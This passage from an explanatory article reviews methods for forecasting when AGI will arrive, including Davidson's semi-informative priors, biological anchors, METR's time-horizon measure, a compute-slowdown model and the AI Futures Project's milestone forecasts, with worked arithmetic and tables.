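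- One forecast had the AI market growing 57-fold from 2016 to 2025, from which Turchin inferred a tenfold rise in researchers.

The Keras estimate is probably the weakest, since one million must include many people who used neural networks without doing research. Turchin noted that growth at that pace could not last, because the world had only about 25 million programmers. He settled on tenfold growth each decade, which means doubling every 3.0 years. He mistakenly gave the doubling time as about 2.2 years, which would mean 23-fold growth each decade.

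He concluded that growth would condense 100 years of research at a constant level into 10 to 15 years. To check this, count effort in units of one year's work by the original number of researchers. If their number grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total effort after *t* years is:

total effort = (e^(*gt*) − 1) / *g*

For tenfold growth in a decade, *g* is ln 10 / 10, or 0.230. Setting the total to 100 gives e^(*gt*) = 1 + 100 × 0.230 = 24.0, so *t* is ln 24.0 / 0.230, or 13.8 years. Turchin's range is therefore right despite the mistake about doubling times. At 18 percent a year, the growth rate of NeurIPS submissions from 2020 to 2025, *g* is 0.166 and *t* is 17.3 years.

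These figures assume that twice as many researchers are twice as likely to find the idea. Turchin acknowledged that returns diminish, because nobody can read every new paper or test every idea. The last column of the table supposes that doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly chance by only 41 percent. (This corresponds to *λ* = 0.5 in the research production function.)

| Yearly growth in researchers | Years needed to match 100 years of constant effort | With diminishing returns |
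|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 11% | 23 | 35 |
| 18% | 17 | 27 |
| 26% (tenfold a decade) | 14 | 22 |
| 37% (doubling every 2.2 years) | 11 | 18 |

Turchin counted from 2012, when the neural network boom began, and got a date of 2022 to 2027. Growth of 18 percent a year moves the date to 2029, or to 2039 with diminishing returns.

The date depends only weakly on the figure of 100 years. If finding the idea needed 1,000 years of constant effort, it would still take under 24 years with effort growing tenfold each decade, so a tenfold error in the difficulty moves the date by only about ten years. Davidson considers this a reason to reject the assumption that every researcher-year has an equal chance of success, because that assumption concentrates the probability of AGI in a short period even though nobody knows within a factor of ten how much research AGI needs.

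Turchin took the 100 years from polls in which experts expected AI by the end of the century. But those experts probably knew that their field was growing and allowed for it. If so, their forecasts already include that growth, and shortening the 100 years to account for it counts it twice.

AGI may also need more than one idea. In one of Davidson's calculations, the chance of finding a single missing piece by 2036 is 20 percent. If three independent pieces are missing, and researchers have looked for all of them since 1956, the chance of finding all three by then is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. One discovery often helps with the next, so real problems are not fully independent, but the crucial-idea argument is still much weaker if even two or three separate ideas are missing. Turchin also notes that many successful ideas in deep learning date from the 1990s or earlier but could not be tested until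 hardware improved. For those ideas, more researchers would have helped less than more compute.

### Davidson's update rule

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Each year this person learns how much labour and compute went into AI and whether AGI has arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson then asks what probability of AGI the person should give in 2021. (Davidson's definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.)

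The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20 percent. Gott's rule also gives 20 percent, or 16 / (64 + 16).

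Laplace's rule has an absurd starting point, though. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*, and a number *v* that controls how much each failure counts:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

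A high *v* suits someone who was confident in the starting estimate and won't revise it much. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures it drops to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10. Davidson mostly uses 1. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then very close to:

P(success within *m* trials) = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m*)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. With 64 years without AGI since 1956 and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. The formula is Gott's rule with 300 hypothetical years of failure added to the field's age.

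Decades of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364 in this calculation. Sceptics often argue from this record that AGI must be far off. Davidson replies that it can justify a probability of a few percent by 2036, but not one close to zero. To get that low, a forecaster must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

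Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
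| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious technologies. The median time to completion for 11 such successes was 75 years. But that list leaves out fields that failed, so the cautious estimate is only a 25 percent chance of success in the first 100 years. The figure for technologies under development in 2020 guards against overly optimistic estimates. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a 1 in 100 chance of success every year, about one should succeed every decade, which seems like too many. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thinks they resemble AGI least.

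Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) criticises the method for depending very heavily on this one number, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons. Davidson agrees that all four arguments are fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could differ from these figures by at least a factor of three. The forecast moves almost in proportion:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
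|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

Other choices matter much less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, and setting *v* to 0.5 lowers it to 3.6 percent. The method is therefore good for working out how much a given amount of failure should change someone's estimate, but they have to get their starting probability from somewhere else.

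### Trials measured by research or compute

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or 100,000 work on AI. To allow for growth, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far.

The percentage comes from the research production function. If research becomes harder as technology improves (*φ* below 1), the level of technology *A* is proportional to a power of total research *R*:

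*A* ∝ *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*))

A 1 percent increase in total research therefore always raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, technology improves by 2.01 percent. Davidson also assumes that every 1 percent improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. This assumption suits someone who does not know whether AGI needs ten times as much research as people have done or 10,000 times as much.

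Davidson then needs a chance of success for each of these smaller trials. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson treats that as normal growth. For a field growing at this rate, the forecast should be the same as with calendar years. At 4.3 percent a year, total research rises by 1 percent about 4.2 times a year. Davidson's preferred estimate for AI is 11 percent, based on paper counts, which gives 10.5 such increases a year. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 normal years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

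(16 × 2.5) / (300 + 64 × 2.5 + 16 × 2.5) = 40 / 500 = 8 percent

Research that grows 2.5 times as fast makes the chance less than 2.5 times as high, because more trials have also failed. Davidson found estimates of the field's growth ranging from 3 to 21 percent a year, which give forecasts from 3.2 to 11 percent. With 18 percent growth, the forecast is about 10 percent. Uncertainty about the number of researchers therefore matters less than uncertainty about the first-trial probability.

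Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a model. He assumes that one doubling of total research is worth about five doublings of compute. This ratio comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result 44-fold over seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled. A normal field takes about 16.5 years to double its total research, so each doubling of compute counts as 3.3 years in a normal field.

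Davidson starts with the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. The largest training run doubled about 59 times between then and GPT-3 in 2020, which counts as about 194 normal years of failure. In a conservative scenario, developers spend $100 million on the largest run of 2036, which adds 11 doublings, or 37 normal years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 37 / (300 + 194 + 37), or 7 percent. In an aggressive scenario, they spend $100 billion, and the chance is about 12 percent.

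Compute has already grown faster than in Davidson's conservative scenario. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or 10.7 doublings. That growth took about five years, compared with 16 in the scenario. If the largest run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, in line with Epoch AI's trend, that will add 7.6 doublings, or 25 normal years. The same formula then gives a 4.5 percent chance of AGI between now and 2030, compared with about 1 percent if trials are calendar years.

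Davidson's central estimate for compute trials is higher, at 15 percent, because it also includes guesses based on biology. One of these is a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, a rough estimate of the computation a human brain does in 30 years. Grok 4 used 500 times that much, so this guess now looks too optimistic. Another is based on the computation done by all animal nervous systems during evolution, estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than any training run has used.

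| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Counting research or compute instead of years thus makes the central estimate two to four times as high. To combine the three definitions of a trial, Davidson gives each a starting weight of 30 percent and leaves 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson then lowers the weight of each definition, by more if it implied a higher chance of AGI before 2020. This gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. The low figure comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and no weight on compute trials. The high figure comes from a first-trial probability of 1/100, a start date around 2000 for most of the counting, and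 an assumed $100 billion training run.

Davidson also calculated how the forecast would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 percent, partly because fewer years remain. The lower figure is still based on the compute growth Davidson expected in 2021.

All these numbers leave out what AI systems can do, which is probably the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence should lower the chance of AGI within the next few years, because the best systems were far from human ability. Today it suggests a higher chance. For example, someone isolated since 1956 would not know that AI models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts do on well-defined problems. A forecaster in 2026 can use Davidson's figure as a starting point, but should be willing to move a long way from it.

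### Why steady growth does not raise the yearly chance

If a trial is a 1 percent increase in total research or compute, steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year. When the total multiplies by *G* each year:

trials per year = ln *G* / ln 1.01

The formula depends on a field's growth rate but not its size. A field that grows 18 percent a year has 16.6 trials a year whether it employs 1,000 people or a million.

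| Yearly growth in the total | Trials per year |
|---|---|
| 4.3% (normal research field) | 4.2 |
| 11% (Davidson's estimate for AI research) | 10.5 |
| 18% (NeurIPS submissions since 2020) | 16.6 |
| 26% (Turchin's tenfold a decade) | 23 |
| 400% (5× growth in training compute) | 162 |

The yearly chance of AGI falls slowly as failures accumulate. On Davidson's figures for research, it was about 0.8 percent in 1957 and 0.5 percent in 2020, although the field grew enormously in that time.

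Turchin's crucial-idea argument gives the opposite result, a yearly chance that rises tenfold every decade. The difference comes entirely from what counts as a trial. If every researcher-year is one trial, a field that grows exponentially has more trials each year. Davidson calculated that Laplace's rule would then give a 71 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent if each calendar year is one trial. Turchin's 2015 formula is essentially the same calculation. Davidson objects that someone using this calculation would remain just as confident about the next year even after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort had failed.

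An intermediate definition takes each year separately and counts every 1 percent increase in the number of researchers at work that year as a trial, counting up from the first few researchers. It allows for duplicated work within a year but not for ideas getting harder to find from one year to the next. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the number of trials per year rises by the same amount every year. Davidson finds the results plausible but sees less theoretical basis for this definition than for one based on percentage increases in the total research done so far.

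The record of AI progress better fits the assumption that equal percentage increases in research inputs produce equal progress than the assumption that every researcher-year does. On Epoch AI's index, capabilities have recently risen by a steady number of points each year while training compute multiplied. If every researcher-year or every FLOP contributed equally, progress should have sped up as inputs grew. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody knows how many points on the index separate current systems from AGI.

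On this view, progress toward AGI speeds up only if the growth rate rises. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, which raised the number of trials from about 40 a year to about 160 at today's growth rate. If a chip shortage cut growth to 1.5× a year, the number would fall back to about 41.

For researchers, the drop would be more gradual, because total researcher-years keep rising after recruitment stops. If a workforce that had long grown 18 percent a year stopped growing, the number of trials would fall from 16.6 to about 14 in the next year, and to about 6 in the tenth year. Research by AI systems could instead raise the number of trials, if it made total research effort grow by a larger percentage each year than human recruitment does.

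## Models that turn input growth into dates for AGI

A forecaster who guesses how much computing power AGI needs can turn growth in compute into a date. The oldest guesses were based on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same comparison around 2000 and each predicted the late 2020s.

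### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report that based its forecast on the compute needed to train a system as capable as a brain, instead of on the brain's running speed. The method, known as biological anchors, combines an estimate of that compute with a forecast of how fast the largest training runs will grow and an allowance for better algorithms. In the model, AGI becomes likely when the effective compute available reaches the requirement, and Cotra's median date for that was 2050.

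If the requirement is *R*, the largest run so far is *C*, and effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, then:

years until AGI = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln *g*

Suppose AGI would take 10³² FLOP with today's algorithms, a figure invented for illustration. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the requirement is 200,000 times higher. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 12× a year. Reaching the requirement would then take ln 200,000 / ln 12, or 4.9 years. A requirement ten times higher would add only 11 months. But if growth in training compute fell to 1.5× a year and algorithms still improved 3×, it would take 8.1 years to reach the original requirement.

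Later models keep the brain-based requirement but let AI speed up its own development. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. They estimate how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20 percent of these tasks to all of them. As AI automates more tasks, research effort grows faster, which improves algorithms and enables AI to automate the next tasks.

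With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Compute has grown and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). This shift of roughly ten years came from new data on growth rates, without any new findings about the brain. Another model, GATE, gives 2034.

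The AI Futures Project considers the record of forecasts based on brain comparisons surprisingly good, mainly because of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. That assessment is generous, since nobody can judge the later forecasts until AGI arrives, and Moravec's first date passed 16 years ago. In its own December 2025 model, the group instead estimated the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon.

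### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records which ones they complete. It measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon from the same curve. If *b* is 0.8, the 50 percent horizon is 5.7 times as long as the 80 percent one.

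The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 (3.3× a year) and has doubled about every four months since then (8× a year). Estimates of the recent rate vary somewhat. When METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of 4 and 4.5 months.

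*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, makes a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes eight more doublings. Models would get there in the autumn of 2029, 4.8 years after o1, if the horizon doubles every 218 days, or in August 2027 if it doubles every four months. If o1's true horizon was half the measured figure, either date would be only one doubling time later, so the growth rate matters much more than the starting level.

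The growth rate is also measured better than the horizons themselves. METR usually treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for people who failed and for tasks whose times METR had only estimated. Each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

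Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy range around 2024, which may have exaggerated the acceleration in time horizons but can't fully explain it, because horizons also grew quickly above that range. Claude Opus 4.6, released about 14 months after o1, had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.3 months between two models that were both above the easy range.

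A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that AI can work alone for 12 hours or take over any job of that length. One of the measure's creators at METR lists several reasons:

- The tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while most long projects involve other people and unclear goals.
- Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
- Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and METR has too few tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon.
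- Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human work that remains, because AI's failures on longer tasks tend to be harder to fix.

According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI time horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when the software is especially easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

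METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 5.3 to 66 hours, and by September 2026 the best models' horizons exceeded the 16 hours that its original tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some skills but were weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

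### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's compute model

Extrapolating the time horizon by date assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what happens if growth in compute slows. Their model has four steps, and all its growth rates are continuous (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor).

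First, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. If a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *ε* percent, then:

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Second, algorithms improve according to the research production function, but with experimental compute *E* as the only input. Researchers' work does not appear. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows in proportion to that compute:

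growth of *A* = *r* × growth of *E*

The ratio *r* is again *λ*/(1 − *φ*). Third, training and experimental compute grow at the same rate as a company's total research compute, which gives:

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

Fourth, OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so the ratio of those rates, *ε*, must have been constant too. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

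Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r*. Multiplying *ε* by 1 + *r* gives 0.885. If compute grows 4× a year, the horizon grows by 4 to the power 0.885, or 3.4×, a year. It therefore doubles every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven-month trend.

Staff and spending also grew steadily over the same years, so two straight lines on a logarithmic chart don't prove that one trend causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and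 the test covered only these two families.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 percent reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80 percent because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

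The most questionable assumption is that more or better researchers make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by giving researchers' work a weight of two-thirds and letting OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6× a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The check covers only human researchers. If AI systems could take over research, labour could grow as fast as companies could run more copies, and the proportional rule would no longer hold. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out progress that speeds itself up without more chips.

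The rule has not fitted the results since it appeared. The time horizon started growing faster in 2024, but compute did not. With the time horizon growing 8× a year and compute growing 4×, the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 1.5 instead of 0.885. The table shows how much this difference matters if growth in compute slows.

| Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubles every (older ratio, 0.885) | Horizon doubles every (ratio since 2024, 1.5) |
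|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.8 months | 4 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months | 5 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.5× | 23 months | 14 months |

In September 2026 the best models had an 80 percent horizon of about three hours, 5.8 doublings short of one month. If compute grows 4× a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5× a year after that, the older ratio implies that models reach a one-month horizon in mid-2032, about two and a half years later than without the slowdown. With the newer ratio, they reach it in August 2028, before the slowdown starts. The delay is now shorter than seven years because some of the doublings have already happened.

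The faster ratio may not last. Developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning in 2024, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. 80,000 Hours says reinforcement learning now takes most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. The acceleration may therefore be a single jump, followed by a return to roughly the old rate.

Cotra has found these results hard to anticipate even a few weeks ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes a January forecast that put the median 50 percent horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026, compared with slightly under 20 hours on the old trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

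### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project includes both of the things that Whitfill and colleagues leave out, human researchers and AI that does research. Its model has three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all AI research without people, and chooses research directions and experiments as well as the best human researcher.
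- A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the best human experts at practically every cognitive task. This comes closest to the usual meaning of AGI.

In the model, effective compute determines what the AI can do, and experimental compute limits how many ideas a developer can test. Human engineers and, increasingly, AI coders supply the labour, which determines how quickly the developer can set up experiments. Research taste, as the group calls it, determines how much the developer learns from each experiment. Once AI does all the coding, experimental compute becomes the bottleneck, and most further acceleration has to come from better taste.

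The model allows for slower growth in chips, spending and recruitment, which delays every milestone, and for AI speeding up research, which brings them forward. In the first version, the forecaster chose the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder and extrapolated METR's trend to it. Anyone who believes that AGI would have an unlimited horizon must expect doublings of the horizon to get easier at some point, but there is very little data on when. One of the METR researchers who created the time horizon measure points out that changing this setting alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

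In August 2026 the group therefore added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. An automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings of the gain. At one doubling every five months, this method gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

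This method also depends on weak measurements. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4×, while a METR study found 1.04× to 1.2×. METR considered its result too low because enthusiastic users were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2× instead of 2× would move the date to May 2029.

The group's third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts for the automated coder still differed widely:

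| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people built the model together and know the same data. Their median dates fall within about two years of each other, but their 90th-percentile dates are spread over forty years because they disagree about how likely something important is to go slowly.

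In November the forecast timelines became much shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4 percent.

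The group now expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Its members put the chance of an AI that dominates top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member, had given the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Several calculations support the new forecast. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. In the runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7× estimate, the median was February 2027. Most of these dates depend on METR's estimate for a single company. If the true acceleration were 1.3×, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share would be only about 1.2× by the same reasoning.

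Outsiders can't check that estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the acceleration may also be temporary, as the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss may have been.

Direct tests of the newest models fit a forecast of 2027 better than a claim that AI can already do all the research. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) reported in November that, in September, it had found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results but had still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

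The group's assessments have moved in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, and in November it judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027. A shift of about two years in eight months is a reason to give the stated ranges more weight than the medians.

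### "By 2030, or progress slows"

Todd's argument is much less detailed. He expects the yearly chance of AGI to be highest while compute and research labour grow fastest, and to fall after about 2028 to 2032 unless AI can sustain its own progress by then.

If equal percentage increases in inputs are equally likely to produce AGI, as in Davidson's model, then slowing compute growth from 3× to 1.5× a year cuts the yearly chance of AGI by nearly two-thirds. The chance would not fall if AGI needed an amount of compute that developers were bound to reach in, say, 2033. Todd's conclusion therefore depends on our not knowing how much compute AGI needs.

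Todd expects compute growth to fall to about 50 percent a year, so that progress that used to take two years takes three to five. The arithmetic for compute alone gives a longer time. Two years at 3× a year multiply compute by 9, and at 1.5× a year the same increase takes:

ln 9 / ln 1.5 = 5.4 years

His estimate is lower because compute is only part of effective compute. He does not show a calculation, but a simple one gives a similar range. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year, or 81-fold in two years. If compute growth then slows to 1.5× a year while algorithms keep improving 3×, effective compute grows 4.5× a year, and the same increase takes ln 81 / ln 4.5, or 2.9 years. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5×, it takes 5.4 years. His estimate of three to five years therefore implies that algorithmic progress slows, but by less than compute growth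 does, which is plausible if researchers have fewer chips for experiments but labs keep hiring.

Todd gives five to seven years if growth in the research workforce slows dramatically too. Full proportionality implies similar figures, with 5.4 years if compute had been growing 3× a year and 6.8 years if it had been growing 4×.

His probabilities suggest a smaller drop in the yearly chance than the slogan does. He puts very roughly 40 percent on transformative AI in the next few years, 30 percent on a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30 percent on everything else. If the fast path means by the end of 2029, the yearly chance averages about 15 percent until then. Half of the remaining probability falls in the following six years, which implies a yearly chance of about 11 percent. If the yearly chance fell in proportion to compute's growth rate, it would drop to about 6 percent, and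 the slower path's probability would be 18 percent instead of 30.

Todd says these probabilities could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the difference means little by itself. But it shows that "AGI by 2030 or a slowdown" leaves a substantial chance of a slowdown followed by AGI. AI could just miss the threshold in 2029 and still cross it a few years later with slower growth.

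### The case for several more decades

People can accept every measurement of compute and staff and still expect AGI to take decades. According to 80,000 Hours, the most influential argument against AGI in the near future is probably Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI. Erdil still expects AI to transform society, but over a longer period.

The strongest version of this view starts by conceding that AI will become superhuman at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. It then makes three claims:

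1. Reinforcement learning needs quick, reliable feedback, and most long or poorly defined work doesn't provide it. AI improves more slowly there, or starts from so low a level that a few more years of fast progress are not enough.
2. Such work makes up a large part of most professional jobs, including research, so people remain the bottleneck.
3. Once AI has taken over the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing quickly. Investment then slows, and progress slows with it.

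The last step is a reply to the hope that AI's earnings will pay for ever more chips. Other delays are possible. AI may need years of real-world data that it can collect only once people use it widely, and inventions may come from making things as much as from thinking about them. Current systems may also need a breakthrough before they can keep learning on the job.

The arithmetic also gives a long timeline if growth slows. The next table assumes that effective compute grows 12× a year until the end of 2029. Its columns compare three cases after that date: no slowdown, compute growth alone slowing to 1.5× a year, and compute growth and algorithmic progress slowing equally. The compute requirements in the table are invented.

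| Extra effective compute AGI needs | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | late 2029 | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| 100,000 times | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10 billion times | 2036 | 2040 | 2049 |

A forecaster who expects AGI around 2049 can therefore agree with Todd about how fast inputs grow and when they will slow, and disagree only about how far today's AI is from AGI. Growth data can't resolve that disagreement because nobody has measured the distance.

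Recent evidence supports parts of both views. Progress in 2026 was fastest in mathematics and programming, as this argument predicts. METR also found the predicted weakness in judgement in its November tests, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that this was no surprise. But according to 80,000 Hours, METR has found that models improve about as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones, from a lower starting point. If that continues, the weakness will delay AGI until AI catches up, which could take only a few years.

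80,000 Hours reports that every group of experts has shortened its timelines dramatically, and that many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years. Yann LeCun, long a prominent critic of language models, said in 2025 that AGI was "several years" away and might not take decades. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents needed another decade to work properly, but two months later he described coding agents as a "powerful alien tool". However, a change of mind about coding agents doesn't show that AI can learn the work that the case for long timelines depends on.

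### How far the dates move when growth rates change

Each row of this table changes one assumption about growth and leaves the rest of the model alone.

| Model and milestone | Change in growth | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AGI | faster growth in compute and algorithms than he assumed | from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Time horizon extrapolated from o1, one month at 50% | doubling every 4 months instead of 7 | from autumn 2029 to August 2027 |
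| Whitfill and colleagues, one month at 50% | compute slows from about 2028 | from 2029 to 2033 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, one month at 80% | compute slows from about 2028 | 7 years later |
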